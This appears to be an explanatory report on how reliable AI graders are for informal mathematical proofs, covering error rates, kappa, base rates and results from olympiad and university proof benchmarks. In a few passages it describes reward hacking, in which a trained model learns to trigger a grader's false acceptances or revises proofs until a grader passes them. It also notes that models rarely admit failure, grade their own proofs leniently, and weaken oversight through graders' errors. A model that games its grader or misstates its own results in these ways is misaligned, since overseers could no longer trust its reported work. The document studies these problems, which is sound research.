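# Reliability of AI Graders for Informal Arguments and Proofs

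## What an AI grader does and how its errors are counted

An AI grader is a language model, like those behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that judges whether a piece of reasoning is sound or how good it is. Researchers also call it a judge or a verifier. They use AI graders on mathematical proofs, student essays and debates between other models, all in ordinary language, because expert readers are slow and expensive. An AI grader can pass reasoning that contains an error or fail reasoning that contains none. How much either mistake matters depends on what share of the texts are sound and on how people use the verdict.

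### Why some reasoning needs a reader

Much of the testing and training of language models on mathematics uses problems with short final answers, which a program checks against a key. These programs make mistakes, mostly by rejecting correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checking, notes that a program that compares strings of characters may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, one rule-based program rejected 10.4% of the correct responses and accepted no wrong ones. A language model doing the same job rejected 16.2% of the correct responses and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones.

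*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), which describes training a model to write and check proofs, gives two reasons why matching final answers fails for proofs. First, a model can reach the right answer through flawed logic or a lucky error, so a right answer is poor evidence that the reasoning is sound. Second, many theorems have no final answer to match, because the problem already states the conclusion and the whole task is to derive it.

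One alternative is a formal proof, written in a language such as Lean that a program can check mechanically. Mathematicians rewrite their argument as code, and once Lean has verified it, colleagues need not check it by hand, as the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains. Lean's creator, de Moura, writes in *Lean* (2026) that trust then rests on a small core program, the kernel, and that users can export a proof and check it independently. The kernel checks only that the code proves the formal statement, not that the statement matches the intended problem. Gupta and Joshi report audits that found benchmark statements that were vacuous or unprovable.

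An informal proof is written in ordinary mathematical prose, like the proofs in journals and exam scripts. It leaves out some steps, and the reader must judge whether they hold. A proof checker can verify it only after someone translates it into a formal language like Lean. Essays on historical questions and debates over policy usually have no suitable formal language.

### One grading call

*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for AI graders built from the problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. One problem asks for a proof that, for any positive integers k and d, every digit of nᵏ written in base 2n is greater than d when n is odd and large enough. In a single call, the grader receives this statement and a candidate solution.

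In what Ospanov and colleagues call the full setting, the grader receives the problem, the candidate text, a reference solution and a marking scheme. The reference solution is a known correct solution for comparison. In this example, it begins with the claim that "large enough" can mean larger than 2ᵏ⁻¹(d+1). A marking scheme lists the steps that earn or lose points on a specific problem; here, one item gives a point for an initial closed-form expression for each digit. In the blind setting, the grader has only the problem and the candidate text, so it must work out what a correct argument would need. In both settings, it returns the errors it has found and a grade from 0 to 7.

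Other graders return less information or use a different scale. Shao and colleagues trained a grader that works without a reference solution. It summarises the problems it finds, then gives 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for a fatal flaw. Human graders often give their judgements in a similar format. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of model-written proofs, they labelled each proof correct or incorrect and wrote a justification. They could also flag borderline cases as uncertain, and did so for fewer than 3% of proofs.

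Shao and colleagues point out that a grader trained only to match expert scores can give a flawed proof the right low score but justify it by citing errors that do not exist. The usual error rates compare only verdicts, so they do not count this as a mistake.

The grading scale also affects the error count. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, told AI graders to answer 0, 1, 6 or 7 and counted 6 or 7 as a pass. The graders therefore had to choose between 1 and 6 for a substantially correct proof with a gap, which a human would give a 4 or 5. Grayzel's strictest rule passed a proof only if all three models passed it. Of the 45 proofs that this rule passed and human graders failed, 32 had a human grade of 4 or 5.

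### False acceptance, false rejection and accuracy

Once the grader's output is reduced to pass or fail, and experts have marked the same texts, two rates describe its errors. The false acceptance rate, which some papers call the leniency rate, is the share of flawed arguments that the grader passes. The false rejection rate, which some papers call the harshness rate, is the share of sound arguments that it fails. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the medical testing terms specificity, which is one minus the false acceptance rate, and sensitivity, which is one minus the false rejection rate.

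A text counts as "sound" here if experts grade it at or above the pass mark, but experts differ. Ospanov and colleagues' two annotators gave the same grade to 58% of solutions and were within one point of each other on 85%. Some counted grader errors are therefore disagreements that two competent humans might also have had.

The base rate is the share of sound arguments among all those submitted to the grader. It does not depend on the grader's skill, but it affects accuracy, the share of all texts on which the grader and experts reach the same verdict, so an accuracy figure is close to useless without it. Human graders had passed 341 of the 1,000 competition proofs that Grayzel used, so a program that fails every proof without reading it would score 65.9% accuracy. On another collection, where experts passed only 21.6%, the same program would score 78.4%.

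### Correlation and kappa

For grades on a scale, researchers mostly report the correlation between the AI grader's grades and the experts'. It is 1 when the two sets of grades rise together in an exact straight line, and 0 when they show no linear trend. Correlation does not depend on the general level of the grades, so it stays the same if the grader adds two points to every grade.

Quadratic weighted kappa is a measure of agreement on graded scales that corrects for chance and penalises large disagreements most. Vaughn and Justice (2015), in *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa*, give the standard definition, which simplifies to

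$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{x,y} (x-y)^2\,O_{xy}}{\sum_{x,y} (x-y)^2\,E_{xy}}$$

Here O with subscripts x and y is the number of texts to which the expert gave grade x and the grader gave grade y. E is the number of such texts one would expect if the two sets of grades were unrelated. Because the differences are squared, a disagreement of seven points counts 49 times as much as a disagreement of one point. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

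Vaughn and Justice also show that the tables are unnecessary. The numerator reduces to the sum of squared differences between the paired grades. The denominator is the average of that sum when the same grades are paired at random.

Kappa drops when two graders differ in the average or spread of their scores, so it cannot exceed a positive correlation on the same data. The two experts in the study by Ospanov and colleagues had a correlation of 0.89 and a kappa of 0.76. Ospanov and colleagues cite 0.70 as an acceptable kappa for automated scoring in education, but caution that this is not a universal rule.

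Neither measure depends on the pass mark. The invented grades below show what can happen as a result. The pass mark is 6, so the expert fails the first seven proofs and passes the last three.

| Proof | Expert | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 6 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 7 | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| 8 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
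| 10 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Grader A has a correlation of 0.95 with the expert, and grader B has 0.94. A's squared differences from the expert add up to 20, where random pairing would give 112, so its kappa is 1 − 20/112, or 0.82. B's kappa is 0.84. These figures are nearly the same for both graders and well above the 0.70 threshold, but A passes three of the seven flawed proofs and B passes none. A's accuracy is 70%, the same as that of a grader that fails all ten proofs.

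Real graders show the same pattern. Grayzel ran two inexpensive models, Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on the 1,000 competition proofs. The rank correlation with the human grades, which compares only the order of the grades, was 0.741 for Gemma and 0.732 for DeepSeek. Gemma passed 183 of the 659 flawed proofs, or 28%. DeepSeek's published precision and recall imply that it passed about 63, or 10%. Choosing the model with the higher correlation would therefore have meant accepting nearly three times as many flawed proofs.

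### Why the base rate matters so much

The false acceptance rate alone is not enough to work out how likely an accepted proof is to be flawed. GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38% of the flawed proofs in *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI graders with experts on university mathematics. Its false rejection rate follows from the published pass rates, which were 67.7% for the experts and 74.1% for the model. Of every 1,000 proofs, 677 were sound and 323 flawed, and the model accepted 741. About 123 of the accepted proofs were flawed (38% of 323), or 17%, and the other 618 were sound. The model therefore rejected 59 of the 677 sound proofs, a false rejection rate of about 9%.

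So about 17% of the accepted proofs were flawed. Now keep both error rates fixed and change only the pile of proofs.

| Sound proofs per 1,000 | Sound proofs accepted | Flawed proofs accepted | Flawed share of all accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 677 | 618 | 123 | 17% |
| 300 | 274 | 266 | 49% |
| 100 | 91 | 342 | 79% |

Even if a grader is fairly reliable on coursework, most of the proofs it approves will be wrong when the problems are ones that the model writing the proofs can almost never solve.

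Holding the error rates fixed is a simplification that probably makes the grader look more reliable than it is. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader that worked without reference answers. Its false acceptance rate rose from 32% to 83% as the model producing the answers got stronger, and it wrongly rejected 49.0% of correct responses in the hardest quarter of problems, against 0.6% in the easiest. Either change would raise the figure in the bottom row above 79%.

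### What people use graders for, and which error costs most

The most familiar use is scoring a benchmark, where developers report the share of a model's answers that the grader passes. Write b for the base rate, a for the false acceptance rate and r for the false rejection rate. The reported pass rate is then, on average,

$$p = b(1-r) + (1-b)a$$

With GPT-5.2 Pro's error rates as a grader, a model that proves 10% of the theorems correctly scores about 43%. False acceptance distorts scores more on a hard benchmark, because most answers are flawed and any of them could be wrongly accepted. On an easy benchmark false rejection matters more, and with these rates the score becomes too low once the true figure passes about 81%. Grading errors also shrink the differences between models, so a real gain of ten points appears as roughly five.

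Lee and colleagues recommend solving the formula for b, which gives b = (p − a)/(1 − a − r), and estimating a and r from a sample that humans have also graded. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that the bias is the same when a grader picks the better of two texts, so win rates need the same correction.

Graders also filter answers. In best-of-n selection, a system produces n answers and keeps the one the grader scores highest. Shao and colleagues extended this by grading each of 64 initial candidate proofs per problem 64 times, then refining the best until one passed all 64 gradings or the rounds ran out. A false rejection here usually wastes some computing time, since another sound candidate may turn up. A false acceptance is usually worse because it ends the search and gives the user a flawed proof. The two errors are comparably serious only when sound candidates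 are very rare.

In training, the grade serves as a reward, and the model becomes more likely to produce whatever earned it. Training tolerates a good deal of random error in the grades. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, showed in a mathematical model and in experiments on programming tasks that the model keeps learning as long as the grader accepts sound answers more often than flawed ones. If the grader accepts flawed answers more often, the model gets worse. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, inverted the test results for a random 20% of groups of attempts at coding problems. The trained model finished within one percentage point of a model trained on clean results, though with so few runs the true loss could be nearly three points.

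Random errors are relatively mild. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the most harmful errors are false acceptances that the model being trained can learn to trigger, even when they are rare at first. Training then encourages reward hacking, in which the model raises its grade by exploiting the grader's errors instead of reasoning better.

The last use is oversight, where a grader checks a deployed model's arguments and decides which to accept without human review. A false acceptance is the more serious error here, because nobody checks the argument again. But false rejections can also weaken oversight. Suppose only 10 of the model's 1,000 arguments are flawed. With the error rates of GPT-5.2 Pro, the grader accepts about 4 of the 10 and sends about 92 arguments to a human, of which 86 are sound. A reviewer who sees about fourteen false alarms for every real error may well start to skim, and could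 then miss the 6 flawed arguments that the grader caught.

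## Competition proofs: AI grades compared with expert grades

Much of the evidence on how well AI graders check proofs comes from mathematical olympiads, contests in which students write full proofs. Researchers have language models write solutions to olympiad problems, then compare the grades that experts and AI graders give them. On pass-or-fail grading, the best AI graders of 2025 agreed with an expert about as often as two experts agreed with each other. They did much worse on a scale from 0 to 7, mostly because they gave weak proofs too many points.

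### Pass or fail: the Open Proof Corpus

*The Open Proof Corpus* contains 5,062 proofs that six models wrote for 1,010 problems. Thirteen judges graded the proofs in four weeks. All had taken part in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the final stages of their country's selection for it. They passed a proof if it would earn at least 5 of 7 points, which allows for a slip that is easy to repair, and failed it if it called a step trivial when the step was not immediately obvious. By this standard, 43% of the proofs were correct.

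Some of the errors are very small. In one proof, DeepSeek's model R1 correctly shows that a sum is at least 3 − S/3 and that S is at least 3, then concludes that the sum is at least 2. This does not follow, because 3 − S/3 is less than 2 when S is greater than 3. The surrounding algebra is fine, and a reader who skims will probably miss the error.

The researchers set aside 292 of the proofs, 36% of which were correct, to test AI graders. The graders saw the problem and the proof but no reference solution. The table shows how often their verdicts matched the human label, both in a single pass and by majority vote of five passes.

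| Grader | Single pass | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.3% | 90.8% |
| Grok 4 | 88.3% | 89.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4% | 88.1% |
| o3 | 83.1% | 84.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.9% | 82.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 70.6% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.4% | 60.8% |
| Failing every proof | 64% | 64% |

Two human judges gave the same verdict on 90.4% of the proofs they both graded. GPT-5 is therefore level with the humans, within a margin of error of about three points on each figure. The comparison is slightly inexact because the human figure comes from double-graded proofs across the whole corpus rather than the 292 test proofs. At the low end, GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length before answering, did worse than a program that marks every proof as failing.

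GPT-5 disagreed with the label on about 31 of the 292 proofs, but its accuracy does not show how many of these were false acceptances and how many were false rejections. Its false acceptance rate would be 17% if all 31 were false acceptances and zero if all were false rejections.

The ranking also depends on the problems. On 560 proofs from the Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, GPT-5 scored 83.6%, the much cheaper o4-mini 83.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 70.9%.

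### How often the experts are wrong

Every figure in the table treats the human label as the truth, so it matters how often the label is wrong. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong. If each judge errs on a share p of the proofs, and their errors are independent, then

$$0.904 = (1-p)^2 + p^2$$

which gives p ≈ 0.05. This is the estimate in *The Open Proof Corpus*: a single judge is wrong about one proof in twenty.

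The estimate assumes that the two judges' errors are independent. Let p be each judge's error rate and q the share of proofs on which both are wrong. The judges disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens on a share 2(p − q) of the proofs. Since they disagreed on 9.6%, p = 0.048 + q, so the error rate is at least 4.8% and rises with q. If the errors are independent, q is about 0.3% and p is about 5.1%. If the errors had a correlation of 0.3, p would be 7.4%, and with a correlation of 0.5 it would be 10.8%. Double grading cannot show which correlation is right, because the judges agree both when they are correct and when they make the same mistake.

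The judges' errors are probably somewhat correlated. The coordinator who reviewed the disagreements found that most came from an error that one judge had overlooked rather than from unclear instructions. An error that one expert overlooks is probably hard to see, so a second expert is more likely than usual to overlook it too. After the first several hundred proofs, the judges also received o4-mini's list of up to four possible problems in each proof. The researchers found no significant change in how often the judges agreed with o4-mini's own verdicts. This is reassuring, but two judges with the same list could still both miss an error that is not on it.

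Overlooked errors also matter because they are all false acceptances. If every human mistake was a false acceptance and 57% of the double-graded proofs were flawed, as in the whole corpus, then the observed disagreement implies that a judge passes about 9% of the flawed proofs, even if the judges' errors are otherwise independent. So 5% is best read as a lower limit, and the experts' false acceptance rate may well be twice as high.

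If 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect grader would score only about 95%. If GPT-5's mistakes were independent of the experts', its 89.3% score would correspond to a true error rate of about 6%. If GPT-5 and the experts tend to miss the same errors, the true error rates of both are higher than these estimates.

### Grades from 0 to 7

A pass-or-fail label doesn't distinguish a nearly complete proof from a worthless one, so Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) collected grades from 0 to 7 in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*. Their dataset, ProofBench, has 435 proofs by o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, covering 145 problems from six competitions held between 2022 and 2025. Five experts graded the proofs using a marking scheme that Gemini 2.5 Pro had drafted for each problem. A second expert also graded 41% of the proofs, and the two grades were within one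 point of each other 87.5% of the time. The experts settled larger differences by discussion.

Given only the problem and the proof, all six AI graders in the main comparison graded too high on average. The best, o3, differed from the expert grade by 1.7 points on average and graded 0.9 points too high overall. GPT-4o differed by 3.0 points and graded 2.6 too high. Giving o3 both a reference solution and the marking scheme cut its average error to 1.0 points and removed its overall upward bias.

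These aids improved the grading of weak proofs most. Where the experts gave 0 to 2 points, o3 without the aids over-scored by 1.7 points on average. Where the experts gave 5 to 7, it graded 0.8 points lower without the aids than with them. The scale explains part of this, since a grader can only err upwards on a proof worth 0 and only downwards on one worth 7. But some errors are far too large to come from ordinary noise. On problem B5 of the 2022 Putnam, o3 with the aids detected that an inequality in the proof fails when certain numbers exceed 1, and gave 1 point. Without the aids, it rated the same proof "essentially correct" and gave 7. Ma and colleagues read the 20 proofs on which the two versions differed most, and found that 80% of them combined a sophisticated presentation with a fundamental logical error.

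They also tested the graders on two small models' proofs, at least 70% of which were worth 0 points. They describe such proofs as easier to grade, and this was mostly true for graders given a reference solution and marking scheme. Without those aids, DeepSeek-R1's grades were off by 3.7 points on average, compared with 2.8 on the stronger models' proofs. It failed to recognise hopeless proofs and gave them nearly half marks.

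Their best grader, ProofGrader, runs o3 five times with both aids and takes the median grade. It still graded 10.8% of the proofs more than one point too high and 12.2% more than one point too low. To find out why, Ma and colleagues read 50 proofs on which at least two of the five runs gave a grade that was off by two points or more.

Proofs that ProofGrader scored too high tended to look complete. In a solution to problem 2 of the 2025 Asia Pacific Mathematical Olympiad (APMO), o3 organised its work much as the marking scheme did, and several of its manipulations were correct. But it rewrote a key condition wrongly, and so falsely claimed that a whole range of number pairs always satisfies the requirement. ProofGrader still gave the solution a high grade. ProofGrader also tended to treat false claims as claims that merely lacked justification. In another APMO solution, R1 asserted that a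 certain function is never negative. That claim has simple counterexamples, and the rest of the argument fails without it, but ProofGrader deducted points only for a gap.

The proofs that ProofGrader under-scored often contained a mistake that did not affect the final argument. In its solution to problem 2 of the 2023 APMO, R1 began with incorrect equations, then started again and found a valid proof. A human examiner grades the final argument, but ProofGrader also counted the abandoned attempt, and in cases like this gave almost no points. In other proofs it deducted twice for the same flaw, or treated everything after one mislabelled point in a geometry proof as unproven.

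Even these error rates are probably too low for new problems, because the grader used the same marking schemes as the experts. A new problem has no scheme that experts have already graded with. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a newly generated scheme for each problem, its average error rose from 0.96 to between 1.16 and 1.20.

### Why a pass-or-fail measure hides over-scoring

Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *RefGrader*, found the same generosity towards weak proofs and showed why it is easy to miss. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to list the errors in a proof and then grade it from 0 to 7, in one call and without a reference solution. One set of proofs was 90 solutions to problems from the IMO Shortlist, the pool from which each year's IMO problems are chosen. The other came from MathArena, a website where human judges grade models on recent competitions. Most MathArena solutions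 had earned 0 points, so the researchers kept only about one in seven of the zero-point solutions.

On the MathArena proofs, the grader's correlation with the human grades was 0.67. It missed the human grade by 2.3 points on average, while a program that gave every proof the average grade would have missed by 1.9. The grader came within one point of the human grade on 32% of the proofs. A program that always gave the most common grade would have done so on 56%.

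Mahdavi and colleagues used a confusion matrix, which shows the grades the AI grader gave to proofs at each human grade. Proofs that humans graded 0 to 3 mostly received a few points too many from the AI grader, which almost never gave less than 3. The two sets of grades matched much better for proofs that humans graded 5 or higher.

If the pass mark is 5, a proof worth 0 that receives 3 points counts as a correct fail, and so does a proof worth 3 that receives 4. Pass-or-fail accuracy does not count either error, because both grades stay below the pass mark. A model can therefore do well on a test like the Open Proof Corpus's and still be unable to tell a half-finished proof from one that makes no progress.

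Giving bad proofs extra points is harmless in a filter that accepts only finished proofs, as long as the bad proofs still score below the pass mark. It does harm when the grades must rank unfinished attempts, for example when a system picks the best of several partial proofs to develop further.

Mahdavi and colleagues argue that a complete proof is easier to grade than an incomplete one because the grader only has to confirm each step. To give an incomplete proof fair credit, the grader must also estimate how far the approach is from working, which is hard if the grader could not finish the proof that way itself. ProofBench offers some support for this, since o3, grading without a reference solution or marking scheme, over-scored proofs by 1.4 points on average on problems it mostly could not solve.

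Their claim that graders separate complete from incomplete proofs well is less well supported. Few proofs in either set had middling grades, so graders were rarely tested on near misses. Over-scoring does sometimes push a failing proof past the pass mark, as with the Putnam proof that went from 1 point to 7.

### Models grading their own proofs

Developers often let a model check its own work. *The Open Proof Corpus* compared how accurately each of four models graded its own proofs and the other three models' proofs.

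| Grader | Own proofs | Average for the other three models' proofs |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76.9% | 86.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.4% | 86.4% |
| o4-mini | 81.3% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 84.4% | 80.3% |

Three of the four models were less accurate when grading their own proofs. Each figure for a model's own proofs has a margin of error of about five points, so the gap for o4-mini could be due to chance, but the gaps for o3 and Gemini are less likely to be. Gemini graded o3's proofs with 91.6% accuracy, so difficulty of grading does not fully explain o3's lower accuracy on them.

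The ProofBench results only partly support the idea that models favour their own proofs. When Ma and colleagues gave three models the reference solutions and marking schemes, each had its largest average error on its own proofs, but not always because it was too lenient. Gemini graded its own proofs 1.4 points too high, R1's 0.5 too high and o3's slightly too low. R1 graded its own proofs a full point too high, but it did the same with Gemini's. o3 graded its own proofs 0.4 points too low. A likely reason for the lower accuracy is that whatever led a model to write a false step also makes the step look right when it rereads the proof.

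### Why accurate averages can hide bad grades

Google DeepMind reports some of the strongest results for AI graders. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) had 14 models attempt the 60 problems of IMO-ProofBench, half of them basic and half advanced, and experts graded all 840 solutions. An AI grader built on Gemini 2.5 Pro then graded the same solutions using a reference solution and grading guidelines. The correlation between the human and AI grades was 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones.

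These are correlations between averages. Each of the 14 data points is one model's average grade over 30 problems, and averaging removes most of the error in the individual grades. A rough calculation shows how much. Suppose that the AI grader's errors on single proofs are independent and have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, which is very poor on a scale of 7. Over 30 proofs, the error in the average shrinks to 2.5/√30, or 0.46 points. The models themselves differ widely. Their human grades on the basic problems ran from 12% to 89% of the available points, with a standard deviation of 1.64 points out of 7. The expected correlation is then

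$$\frac{1.64}{\sqrt{1.64^2 + 0.46^2}} \approx 0.96$$

So even a grader this poor could produce the reported figure. For comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro without any aids had a typical error of 2.4 points on ProofBench, measured in a similar way. Google's grader probably had a smaller error because it had a reference solution and guidelines, but the correlation of 0.96 is not evidence of that.

The correlation also depends on how much the models differ in ability. For 170 internal systems that Google developed while working toward its 2025 IMO entry, the correlation was 0.87 on the advanced problems. These systems were probably closer in ability than the 14 public models, so the same grading errors would distort their ranking more.

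To test the grading of single proofs, Luong and colleagues built IMO-GradingBench, which has 1,000 expert-graded solutions to the 30 advanced problems. The AI grader sees only the problem and the solution, and classifies the solution as correct, almost correct, partial or incorrect. The four categories are roughly equal in size, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time. The most accurate of the five models, o3, was right 54.0% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 44.3% of the time. Many of the mistakes were between neighbouring categories. When the categories were converted back to points, the models' average errors ranged from 18.4% of the scale (about 1.3 points) to 30.2% (about 2.1 points). The version of Gemini Deep Think that had reached gold-medal standard at the IMO had the smallest average error, but it chose the wrong category for half of the solutions.

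As Luong and colleagues point out, the figures are lower because there is no averaging and the graders have no reference solution or guidelines. But even the better-equipped grader made serious mistakes. In one solution, a model showed that a quantity A is at least B and also at least C, then wrongly concluded that B is at least C, and the grader missed the error. In another, a model found a new approach to a geometry problem but left out a condition in its main lemma. The human grader gave the solution 6 of 7 points because the condition is easy to add, but the AI grader marked the entire solution as wrong.

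A correlation of 0.96 therefore justifies using the grader to rank models of clearly different ability, but not trusting its grade on any one proof.

### Newer graders

The graders discussed so far all date from 2025 or earlier. The closest comparison with newer models is Grayzel's 2026 test of five of them on IMO-GradingBench. On a sample of 200 proofs, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the human pass-or-fail decision 85.5% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84.0%. The open model GPT-OSS-120B reached 87.5% but averaged 85.1% over four runs. A grader that failed every proof would have agreed with the human decision 71.5% of the time.

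These figures are far better than the 44% to 54% of 2025, but the task was easier. Grayzel's graders had a reference solution, and only their pass-or-fail decisions counted, while the earlier models had to pick the correct category out of four. It is impossible to tell how much of the difference comes from better models.

The published figures are enough to calculate the two error rates. Opus 4.7 passed 25 of the 143 proofs that humans had failed and failed 4 of the 57 that humans had passed. These are the only counts that fit both its agreement with the human grades and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The same calculation for Gemini 3.1 Pro gives 26 and 6. The rates varied more on the full set of 1,000 proofs, which Grayzel ran only with the cheaper models.

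| Grader | Proofs | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 200 | 17% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 200 | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1,000 | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,000 | 10% | 19% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1,000 | 28% | 5% |

Even when given a correct solution, two expensive 2026 models passed about one in six of the proofs that experts had failed. Some of these were probably near misses worth 4 or 5 points, which Grayzel's grading scale could not represent.

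Other results from 2026 are consistent with slow or modest progress, but none measures it directly. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a report on an Nvidia model, used a newer DeepSeek model to regrade another system's solutions to the 60 IMO-ProofBench problems. The total was within 4 percentage points of the human graders' total, but this is again an average. *QED-Nano* (2026), which describes training a small model to write proofs, compared several possible graders, partly on 438 human-graded solutions from MathArena, and found minimal differences between them. Its measure ignored any generosity that a grader shows equally to all attempts at a problem, because this does not affect the training method. In the newest comparison, from October 2026, Ospanov and colleagues tested 20 models on 48 olympiad solutions with planted errors, and no model agreed with the experts as well as the experts agreed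 with each other.

AI-written proofs have improved quickly. On the advanced problems of IMO-ProofBench, the best expert-graded score in the 2025 study was 65.7%, and by March 2026 a system called Aletheia had reached 91.9%. The flawed proofs in these collections come from older models, and the errors that remain in newer proofs may be harder to find.

### Where competition proofs stop being a guide

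Competition problems are unusually easy to grade. The statement is true, a good student can find a proof, and the official solution is usually public, so it may have been in the grader's training data. *The Open Proof Corpus* tested how much seeing the solution matters by giving it to the graders. Their accuracy changed by between −2.7 and +4.7 points, which the researchers judged not significant. Having seen the solution in training therefore seems to explain little of the pass-or-fail results. It could explain more of the results on finer scales, since a reference solution reduced the errors of all six graders in ProofBench's main comparison.

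The problems are also mostly at school level, including about 84% of those in the Open Proof Corpus. Graders do worse on some harder material, such as the university-level proofs in QEDBench.

Competition proofs are short enough to check quickly. Each judge for the Open Proof Corpus graded about 15 proofs a day, and the researchers designed the process so that nobody would have to spend hours on one problem. A specialist may need weeks to check a research paper. Error rates per competition proof do not measure how often a grader would miss one false step among hundreds, or fail to notice that a theorem cited from another paper does not quite apply.

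Finally, the models wrote the flawed proofs without feedback from the graders in the test, so nothing had shaped the errors to get past those graders. The models still rarely admitted failure. Of more than 1,700 incorrect proofs in the Open Proof Corpus, only 114 said that the model had failed to solve the problem, even though the instructions had asked for such admissions. If a system instead keeps revising a proof until a grader approves it, the surviving errors are the ones that this grader misses, and its false acceptance rate on ordinary proofs no longer predicts how often it will accept a flawed one. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026), which tested a method for solving competition problems with existing models, therefore had both an AI grader and human experts grade some of its results, and treats a gap between the two as a possible sign of reward hacking.

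## University proofs: AI grades compared with expert grades

AI graders do worse on proofs from university courses than on competition proofs. In the largest comparison, even the grader with the lowest false acceptance rate passed 38% of the proofs that experts had failed. On student work, some graders instead mark down sound reasoning.

### How QEDBench works

Gonzalez and colleagues built QEDBench from 272 problems in ten fields, including analysis, algebra, combinatorics and graph theory. The problems, which range from late undergraduate to early graduate level, come from textbooks and qualifying exams but were reworded to make memorised solutions less useful. Five models (Gemini 3.0 Pro, GPT-5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, o3-deep-research and DeepSeek-Prover-V2) wrote more than 1,300 proofs. Forty-eight experts, all with at least some doctoral coursework, spent over 1,000 hours grading them.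 Two experts graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements.

The possible scores are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 1, and a proof passes if it scores 0.9 or higher. A proof with a small oversight, such as a fine point left unexplained, can still get 0.9. A proof with a small but real error gets 0.75 and fails, even if the error affects nothing else.

GPT-5.2 Pro drafted a marking scheme for each problem, and the experts revised the schemes. Seven AI graders then used them to score the proofs.

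### Why a matching pass rate can mislead

The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2%, which is closer to the experts than any other grader came. By this measure it looks well calibrated, but most of its errors cancel out. Of the 323 flawed proofs in every 1,000, DeepSeek-V3 passed 39.6%, or about 128. It also failed 12.3% of the 677 sound ones, or about 83, which was the highest false rejection rate of the seven graders. The number it passed was therefore

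$$677 - 83 + 128 = 722$$

This total is only 45 too high, but DeepSeek-V3 gave the wrong verdict on 211 proofs. If it had failed another 45 sound proofs, its pass rate would have matched the experts' exactly, but its wrong verdicts would have risen to 256.

The table compares it with the graders at the two ends of the range. The accuracy figures, and the false rejection rates of GPT-5.2 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, are calculated from the published rates.

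| Grader | Pass rate | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | 9% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | 2% | 74% |
| Passing every proof | 100% | 100% | 0% | 68% |

Llama 4 Maverick passed three quarters of the flawed proofs, about twice the share that GPT-5.2 Pro passed. Its accuracy was only eight percentage points lower because only a third of the proofs were flawed.

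### Lenient in combinatorics, harsh in complex analysis

The AI graders' bias varied by field. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick scored an average of 0.36 higher than the experts, and Qwen 2.5 Max 0.30 higher. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 scored an average of 0.14 lower than the experts, and Grok 4 0.15 lower. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that experts accept familiar steps in a contour integral without comment, while the AI graders require every step to be written out. They think the AI graders reward combinatorics arguments that look rigorous but contain errors.

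Differences between fields in the share of sound proofs may explain part of the pattern. The models solved nearly all the complex analysis problems but did badly in combinatorics, where only 27.3% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's proofs and 9.1% of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's passed. If DeepSeek-V3's overall error rates held in every field, it would pass 54% of the proofs in a field where 30% are sound, and look very lenient. In a field where 95% are sound, it would pass 85% and look harsh.

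Gonzalez and colleagues give only differences in scores and pass rates, without the error rates for each field that would show how much of the variation is real. The sample for complex analysis is probably also small. When they searched the web for existing solutions, only six of the 214 problems they could classify were from that field.

### Changing the marking scheme

To test whether better instructions would help, Gonzalez and colleagues had the AI graders rescore everything under a stricter scheme. It penalised using advanced theorems without deriving them, as an undergraduate course might. GPT-5.2 Pro's correlation with the experts fell from 0.69 to 0.67, and its average error rose from 0.13 to 0.14. The team concludes that the standards a model already applies to proofs largely override the instructions.

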